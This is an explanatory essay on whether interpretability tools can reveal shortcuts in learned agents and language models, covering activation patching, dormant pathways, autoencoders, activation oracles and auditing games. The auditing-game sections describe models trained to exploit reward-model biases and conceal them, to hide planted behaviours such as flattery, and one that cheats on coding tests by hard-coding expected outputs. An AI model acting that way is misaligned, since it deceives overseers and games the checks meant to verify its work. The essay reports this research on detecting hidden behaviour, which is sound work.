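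This is good evidence that the network uses the signal, but it does not track the signal robustly. The mouse reached the cheese in only 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between routes and the cheese was outside its training corner. In many of the remaining mazes, the mouse headed for the corner. The choice depended partly on the layout, and a formula using three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The mouse resembles the mixed docking agent, except that the balance between signal and proxy changes from maze to maze. Even the hand edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner.

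The study also depended on conflict cases. Mini and colleagues identified the channels by placing cheese all over the maze, whereas the training levels kept it in one corner. With only training levels, they would have had to rely on small changes in the cheese's position within that corner, where heading for the cheese and heading for the corner are nearly the same.

Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that such edits change behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that they reveal *the* mechanism or that the result will generalise. The 11 channels clearly influence the mouse's route, but predicting where it will go in an unfamiliar maze would also require knowing what the undiscovered circuits do and when the pull of the corner is stronger.

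## When does an intervention give the wrong answer?

An intervention can lead an investigator to underestimate or overestimate how much an agent relies on a cue. Either error can make a shortcut look like robust tracking. An investigator who underestimates the agent's reliance on brightness (the shortcut), or overestimates its reliance on flicker (the signal), will trust an agent that follows brightness. The reverse errors make a robust tracker look like a shortcut. They are less dangerous because they usually lead to retraining an agent that was fine.

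### Backup components

Suppose the brightness-follower has one component that passes the position of the brightest light to the steering, and a backup that takes over if the first fails. The beacon is 20 degrees to the right and is also the brightest light. An investigator ablates the first component and sees the boat turn 14 degrees instead of 20, so brightness seems to account for only 30% of the steering. It accounts for all of it, because the backup also uses brightness. In a robust agent, a backup for the flicker would cause the opposite error, understating how much the agent relies on the flicker.

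Language models compensate in this way, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers one at a time and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which can favor backups by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

A component that compensates for an ablation isn't always a backup for the part removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict who receives something in a sentence. When the three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output were ablated, two later heads accounted for 39% of the repair. These two heads normally suppress names that earlier heads have copied, so they suppress less when there is less copying.

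*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports imperfect self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models. The experiments replaced each head's output with its output on a different input, so the problem also affects patching. Investigators can use the same experiments to measure self-repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the output and how much the output changes when that contribution is replaced.

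Another precaution is to intervene earlier, on the activations that both the usual component and its backup read. For the docking agent, this means overwriting the stored position of the brightest light instead of disabling the components that read it. This method still fails if the agent stores the position twice.

### Shortcuts that need two changes

Patching one variable at a time does not reveal the shortcut in the agent that follows the brightest light only in rain. The agent's steering is (1 − r)f + rg, where r is 0 when the lens is dry and 1 when it is wet. In the base scene, the lens is dry and the beacon is the brightest light, 20 degrees to the left. The investigator patches in r = 1, g = 20, or both.

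| Patched | Steering |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20° left |
| Rain only | 20° left |
| Brightness only | 20° left |
| Both | 20° right |

Kadu and colleagues propose measuring the interaction directly, with what they call a four-point transport contrast. For two components, it is

Y(both changed) − Y(first changed) − Y(second changed) + Y(neither changed),

where Y is the output. If the two effects simply add up, the contrast is zero. Here, counting right as positive, it is 20 + 20 + 20 − 20 = 40 degrees. If the first component feeds the second, this requires clamping the second while changing the first, which ordinary patching does not do.

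In Kadu and colleagues' class of cubic polynomials, patching one component at a time leaves 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined with two variables and 71.4% with five. These figures assume affine connections, in which a component's output is a fixed multiple of the previous one's plus a constant. Patching misses less with other connections. In the two-variable cases that Kadu and colleagues analyse, it can miss only terms of degree five or higher when the connection is a normalisation step, and it misses no polynomial terms when the connection is a softmax, which turns scores into proportions.

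The proposed remedy is joint patching, which sets both components at once. For the idealised connections, a grid with at least four values of each variable determines the whole cubic class. The problem was less extreme in real networks. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching one component at a time never missed any cubic term completely. But in 171 of those runs, the mean-square effect of the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as large under joint patching.

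An intervention with a large blind spot may still miss nothing in a particular circuit. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, the median change was only 2.62%, which counts in favour of ordinary patching. However, the experiment fixed the copying component's output, so it did not test whether earlier components change that output. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was also inconclusive, because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues therefore treat the result as exploratory.

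The number of tests needed for joint patching also grows quickly. A network with 100 components has 4,950 pairs. An investigator who has not thought of rain also has no particular reason to test it together with brightness.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce an effect that the network never produces by itself. This risk is greatest when the investigator searches for the part to patch. *Distributed alignment search*, a popular way to do this, uses gradient descent to find directions in the activations that, when patched, change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

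Suppose a brightness-follower has three activations. The first stores the position of the flicker, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is zero in every scene. The third stores the position of the brightest light. The boat's steering is twice the second activation plus the third, so setting the second to a nonzero value would change the steering.

In the base scene both lights are 20 degrees to the left, giving activations (−20, 0, −20). In the source scene only the flicker has moved to the right, giving (20, 0, −20). The agent steers left in both. But if the investigator patches along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the activations become (0, 20, −20), and the boat turns 2 × 20 − 20 = 20 degrees to the right, toward the flickering light, as a robust tracker would. This happens because the difference in the first activation set the size of the patch, and the patch also changed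 the second activation, which controls the steering. If the unused activation stored brightness and the agent steered by the flicker, the same kind of patch would make a robust tracker look like a shortcut.

The example adapts a toy network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. They expect such pairs to be common in the MLP layers of language models, which process each word position separately. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions have no effect on later layers.

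Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to". GPT-2 small completes this with "Mary", partly by using information about which name came first. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to reverse that information, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed little to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that does not affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

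They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is hard to explain if the search finds only what the layer has learned.

The same search succeeded when Makelov and colleagues trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. After they removed the direction's disconnected part, which the name-copying heads ignore, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%. They recommend this comparison as a test. If a direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, the patch probably works through a dormant pathway.

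Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the test to the toy network, which copies its input to its output through the third activation alone. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the third activation gives the correct output, 5. Removing the part of this direction that does not affect the output lowers the result to 1.8, so the direction fails the test, although both groups consider it genuine.

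That number depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than one unit, as Wu and colleagues do. If it is rescaled to unit length, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the misleading direction, because the toy network's output reads only one direction. The test therefore cannot separate the two. It has more directions to use in GPT-2, where later layers can read up to 768 from an MLP layer.

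Wu and colleagues also interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because patching that direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task like this, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half the preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained this way only has to carry over the source's answer, and it may not work for any other pair.

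Wu and colleagues think these directions reflect how networks really distribute information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. The two groups disagree less about the toy network than this suggests, since Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its coordinates makes the misleading direction play the role of the genuine one.

An intervention can mislead a developer who wants to know where the boat will go. In the docking example, the patched agent turns towards the flicker, but the unpatched agent ignores it.

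### Unnatural states

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input produces, and dormant pathways are one case of this wider problem. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the states that inputs produce form a circle. Combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its highest point gives a state outside the circle, √2 times the radius from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove a similar result for most other shapes and measure such departures in three common kinds of intervention on real networks.

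A departure from the network's natural states is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful, or "pernicious" in their term, if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate. In one of their examples, a small network adds up the outputs of three units and answers "A" if the total is positive. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The investigator adds the average difference between A and B states to a B state. For one of the two B inputs, the answer changes to "A" only because the third unit switches on. The change wrongly suggests that the added vector captures how the network recognises natural A inputs.

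An investigator who tests a patch in only one context can also miss the damage. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that the same patch gives the expected answer in one context and a third answer, "C", in another.

They reduced the departures by adding a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps patched states close to natural ones. With a small penalty, the method remained as accurate as before on a Llama-based language model. But they had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they acknowledged that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways.

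In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) developed a way to detect the harmful kind. To create cases where they knew the truth, they planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them. They could tell whether an intervention's success had depended on the pathways by switching the pathways off and repeating the intervention.

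A patched state's distance from natural states was a poor warning sign. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. The patched states in these successes tended to be closer to natural states than those in genuine successes.

The *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* test records the activation range of each neuron downstream of the patch in natural runs that give the same answer. It then forces those neurons to stay within their recorded ranges in the patched run and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. If most of that preference disappears, the answer depended on unusual activity. The test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges.

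The test was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 on five of six model-task pairs, but 0.48 on the sixth. Liu and Chen regard this kind of pathway as an open problem.

Interventions trained to succeed were especially likely to use planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes came mainly through the more visible kinds of pathway. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unusual later activity cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%. The penalty helped little when Liu and Chen excluded the genuine directions from the search. The search succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on the pronoun task still came mainly through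 these pathways.

The results are more reassuring for unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. The main exception was a restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did. The same measure detected 80% to 94% of the successes that used a visible planted pathway, so it would probably have detected such pathways in unmodified models if they were common. It detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used unusual combinations, so it provides little evidence about how common those are.

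This test can also wrongly dismiss evidence of a shortcut that has not yet failed. Suppose a docking agent steers by the flicker but has a unit that switches on when the flicker and the brightest light are more than 30 degrees apart, and then turns the boat towards the brightest light. The unit stays off on every ordinary night. If an investigator patches in a bright light on the other side, the unit switches on and the boat turns. If the normal ranges come only from ordinary nights, Hidden-Pathway Contribution will wrongly attribute the turn to a mechanism the agent does not use. A real trawler would switch the unit on too, so the patch gave the right answer. The natural runs used for comparison should therefore include conflict scenes if any are available. Without them, keeping patched states close to the training data can hide a real shortcut.

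### Effects larger than the whole

Learned directions often change the output more than copying the entire state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this excess with a calculation that is exact for a linear agent and a first approximation for others. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w record how strongly the output responds to each activation. Copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). This exceeds the effect of the whole state when the remaining directions push the output back. The largest possible effect of a single direction is

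½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|),

where the bars denote length. This is greater than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way.

The mixed docking agent steers by 0.7f + 0.3g. Suppose the source scene differs from the base scene only in that the brightest light is 40 degrees further right.

| Patched | Change in f | Change in g | Change in steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 0° | 40° | 12° |
| Direction with the largest effect | 18.4° | 27.9° | 21.2° |
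| Everything else | −18.4° | 12.1° | −9.2° |

The direction with the largest effect changes f as well as g, although the flicker has not moved. Brightness therefore seems to control 53% of the steering (21.2 degrees out of 40) instead of 30%, so an agent that mostly follows the flicker looks like one that mostly follows brightness. A similar search for the flicker's direction would give 73% instead of 70%, and the two shares would add up to 126%. The error inflates the share of whichever cue the investigator searches for, and in this example it inflates the less important cue's share more.

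The usual training objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding larger effects, which encourages it to find directions that have more effect than replacing the whole input. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a short movie review with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Copying the entire last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole review, which they call the total effect. The learned direction changed the answer by about three times the total effect.

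Across fourteen models, the learned direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Changing only the training objective, from producing the largest effect to matching the total effect, typically brought the result within about 3% of the total effect. This is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective, not the network.

The discrepancy can be even larger inside the network. At the review's verb in one middle layer, copying the whole state moved the answer by about 0.1 of the total effect, while patching the learned direction moved it by 0.86. Most of this excess arose because the patch increased attention from the last word to the verb. The excess nearly vanished when Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its original values.

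They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Because a place may matter only in combination with another, they also measure what copying it adds when one other part of the sentence is copied too, and use the larger of the two effects. If the learned effect is larger still, the investigator should attribute the excess to the search. If the learned direction has a clear effect but copying the whole state does not, the investigator should not conclude that the network uses that place. They found this pattern at 4,300 of the 18,221 places they tested in six small models, though the median learned effect there was only 4% of the total effect.

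Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state shows which effect is larger, but not whether the investigator has found the right variable. A good direction can have a larger effect than the whole state. Makelov and colleagues' successful direction reduced GPT-2's preference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. A misleading direction can also have exactly the same effect as the whole state, as one does in their toy network.

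As with other uses of patching, the comparison works for the docking agent with a dormant pathway only if the scenes separate the cues. If only the flicker moves, copying all three activations leaves the boat heading left, which shows that the direction is misleading. But if the flicker and the brightest light move together, copying everything turns the boat 20 degrees to the right, just as the misleading direction does. The check then passes, and the investigator still believes that the agent follows the flicker.

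Another remedy is to choose the directions without using the output. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide a network's activations into groups of directions that vary as independently as possible. They tested the groups on known circuits in GPT-2 small by patching one group at a time and measuring how strongly the effects were concentrated in a few groups. Their method averaged 0.71 and a random division averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean highly concentrated.

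This removes the incentive to find large effects, but it would probably not separate two cues that have always agreed. The method merges groups that share too much information, and in ordinary scenes the positions of the flicker and the brightest light carry the same information.

### Algorithms that fit any network

So far the investigator has patched single activations or linear directions. The theory of causal abstraction also allows more complicated mappings between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the mapping, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. These include that the activations still distinguish every input, and that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs on the inputs in question.

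A powerful enough mapping can itself perform the computation that the investigator attributes to the network. For the brightness-follower, the mapping could reconstruct the scene from the activations, find the flickering light, and carry out the swap that the algorithm requires. It could then choose activations that make the boat steer to the resulting position. On ordinary scenes, where the flickering light is also the brightest, the agent would score perfectly as an implementation of "find the flickering light and steer to it". An equally powerful mapping would let a flicker-follower match "find the brightest light".

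Sutter and colleagues showed this problem in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Their mappings still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task of choosing the right name. The mappings also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are not stored that way. Too strict a limit on the mapping may miss a real mechanism, too loose a limit may find one that doesn't exist, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between them. Researchers can check a high score by fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the agent. If the copy scores almost as well, the trained agent's score is not evidence about what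 it learned. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mappings needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the mapping's complexity may itself be informative.

More than one explanation can pass, even with modest mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that aligned with the same network. A single algorithm could also align with different parts of one network.

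An investigator can sometimes predict the boat's course without choosing between explanations of the docking agent. Two accounts might place the flicker's position in different activations, but both imply that the boat will ignore a trawler's floodlight. The choice matters when two accounts fit all the evidence from ordinary scenes but imply different responses to the trawler. An investigator who stops at the first explanation that fits will not find out whether there is a conflicting one.

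## What if nobody has guessed the proxy?

Conflict tests and patching both start from a suspected cue, so designers who never think of brightness could test the docking agent thoroughly and still miss the shortcut. Some tools don't require a suspected cue. They describe what a network's activations contain, and the investigator looks through the descriptions for anything that shouldn't matter. These tools have helped investigators find quirks that researchers planted in language models, but they didn't help in a 2026 test on behaviour that nobody had planted.

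### Tools that describe activations

A *sparse autoencoder* takes the activations h from one point in a network and returns a short list of features, each with a strength. It holds a large collection of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and approximates h by

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where nearly all the strengths f are zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the calculation that picks the strengths, so that the sum comes close to h while using few features. This requires no labels. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a description of it. The collection can be very large: Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use two million features.

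The preference for short lists can lead the autoencoder to merge two cues that always agree into one feature. Suppose two of the docking agent's activations hold the positions of the flickering light and the brightest light, and both are 20 degrees to the right. The autoencoder could rebuild (20, 20) from a flicker feature and a brightness feature, each with strength 20, or from one combined feature along (1/√2, 1/√2) with strength 28.3. The combined feature makes a shorter list, so training on ordinary scenes favours it. Someone looking at those scenes would probably label it "beacon to the right", and brightness would not appear on the list. Adding harbour footage with no beacon in view would probably produce a brightness feature as well, but the autoencoder could still use the combined feature whenever the beacon was the brightest light.

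An *activation oracle* takes activations from a language model and a question in plain English, and answers the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the models under study to do this, using about a million examples. Some examples asked about instructions the model had received, such as to act like a pirate. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was favourable, or asked for the words just before or after those that had produced the activations. To insert an activation vector v, they rescaled it to the length of the oracle's own activation u at that point and added it to u, giving u + |u|v/|v|.

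One test of the oracle used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When asked directly, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the text the model was reading, and the oracle had never trained on activations from a model with a secret. However, the oracle was often wrong, and it tended to answer even when it had little evidence.

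An oracle's answer can also be correct without reflecting anything the model has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a confounder called text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. If an investigator asked a similar oracle which light the docking agent was steering towards, it could reconstruct the scene and give the same answer as an onlooker, "the beacon".

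A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a single activation vector in a few short paragraphs, without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model together. One copy turns the activations h into a description, and the other is trained to rebuild h from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between h and the rebuilt version. Both copies are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished pairs captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

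This training does not reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions mainly for recurring themes.

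Used this way, the tool helped researchers explain a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to guess the user's native language from faint cues. They then found training examples that could have taught it this, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

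### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a goal or quirk in a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, specially chosen dataset), and investigators try to find the goal or quirk without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model exploited biases in its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. The reward model's score was the proxy for the signal, which was what users want. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found the hidden objective.

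Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an AI agent as the investigator and a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target. The target had been trained on invented documents about a study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it did so. The investigator won if it discovered that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

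Investigators with a natural-language autoencoder could win without searching the target's training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. Typically, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. However, the natural-language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found, and one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. It was most useful for explaining odd behaviour that the investigator had already seen, and a shortcut that has never failed produces no odd behaviour to explain.

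Sheshadri and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which does not read activations, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the target model continues.

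Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. With the stricter training, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about proposed laws on AI. In one version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features about AI governance and criticism of governments had prompted the investigator to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals.

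Useful evidence did not always lead to the right guess. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder provided a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

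### Reading the whole policy

The shortcut would be easier to find if the agent's entire rule were short enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in an action. In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal in a small grid without stepping into lava. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved.

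The agent solved this task consistently, so its scores didn't reveal a problem. But the tree showed that it had learned only to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural-network agents trained on the same task failed in the same way, but they had no short list of rules that someone could have read to predict the failure. The researchers then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random places, and it learned to recognise the goal and walk into it.

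This is close to the case that matters here, because reading the policy exposed a shortcut before it failed, and nobody had to guess beforehand that the agent followed walls. A reader who can see the whole policy can check whether it uses the signal. If a docking tree never tests for flicker, it cannot be tracking the beacon's signature, even if nobody knows what it follows instead. A list of features or a written description doesn't allow this check, because it may be incomplete.

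The experimenters had a reason to look, since the grid's designers built it to expose this kind of failure. The method also works only for policies that a small tree can express. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes (questions and actions combined). On a simulated lunar landing, their average reward was −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, notes that tree-based models struggle with images and text. A docking tree would therefore need a list of lights with their flicker rates and brightness instead of raw camera images, and someone would have to decide what to include.

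Training a neural network first and then fitting a tree to imitate it does not solve the problem. The drop in reward from network to tree had an effect size of 2.5 to 3.4, where 0.8 counts as large. A tree that imitates the network this badly might lack the network's shortcut or contain one the network doesn't have.

### A test on behaviour nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested the three activation-reading tools on behaviour that language models had picked up in normal training. They had helped develop two of the tools themselves, the activation oracle and the natural-language autoencoder. To build the test they created CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure with four steps:

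1. **Sample.** Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Have an AI agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.
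4. **Verify.** Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, its first input, then adds its second input. So `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma put the range at 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. This shortcut is natural because programmers usually name inputs for what they do.

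The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. Renaming the inputs changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because each comes from an idea the investigator thought worth testing.

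A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the AUROC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
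|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Giving the predictor more tool calls made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings.

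The predictor did take the interpretability tools into account. In the `randomNum` case, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues report that a description of Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max" helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. Other descriptions misled it. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had correctly suspected the default.

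Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the outputs usually mention both the feature that an edit changes and the behaviour, but not that one causes the other. They checked this for the natural-language autoencoder on 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions that the predictor looked at stated the causal link for only 3 claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions for every word in the conversation raised this only to 1.2%, so the predictor had not simply looked in the wrong places.

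Weaker hints were common. Descriptions supported the proposed link for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But adding these hints to the predictor's estimates from the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

Even a perfect description has the same limitation as a probe. If the flicker-follower and the brightness-follower each store the positions of both the flickering light and the brightest light, then in an ordinary scene "flickering light to the right, brightest light to the right, turning right" would be true of either one.

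### Why planted quirks may be easier to find

The tools' success in auditing games may depend partly on how researchers plant the quirks. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow topics. They ran each model on the same unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. Adding a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For example, when they asked a model trained on false facts about baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced something resembling a cake recipe.

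An AI investigator with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, after at most five exchanges with each. Without it, the best investigator managed 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Since every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, the model can improve its training score by representing that subject even when it is irrelevant.

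Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data weakened the traces that narrow training leaves. With equal amounts of unrelated text and narrow data, the investigator on average could no longer identify even the general subject. Mixing sometimes weakened the planted facts too, so the missing traces don't account for all of the added difficulty.

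An ordinary shortcut would probably not stand out in this way. An investigator who finds cats in a model's activations during a conversation about tax has good reason to be suspicious, but finding brightness in a docking agent's activations would not seem odd, because harbours have lights. If the agent has followed brightness since it first learned to dock, there is also no earlier version that docked without the shortcut to compare it with.

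But traces cannot explain every success. General conversation made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' secret-word models, to make the secrets less conspicuous, and the oracle still beat earlier interpretability methods on them. Nobody planted the tendency to answer in Russian either. Still, good results in an auditing game are weak evidence that a tool would find a shortcut learned in ordinary training. CHIVE's results are more relevant because its behaviours arose that way.

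### What CHIVE did not test

CHIVE may still understate what the tools can do. Most of its behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. The predictor also started with the full conversation, which often contained enough information to judge the claim. Nobody knows how much better even a perfect tool could have done, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

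Each claim in the test also named a possible cause, so the predictor only had to judge whether that cause mattered. A tool might be poor at this but good at suggesting causes that nobody had considered, which is what investigators need when they have no proxy in mind.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues doubt that this explains much. They took four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, and asked two older versions of Claude to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the correct cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the unexpected use of Russian, the older model guessed the faulty training data within three tries in all ten attempts, and the newer model did so in six of ten.

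Those guesses started from a description of something odd. A model could also be asked to list the cues a successful docking agent might be following, and brightness would probably be near the top. The list might omit a cue that depends on how the network receives its input, like the green colour channel that some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents relied on. A description of the activations could reveal a shortcut like that even if the list omitted it. Neither the auditing games nor CHIVE tested this.

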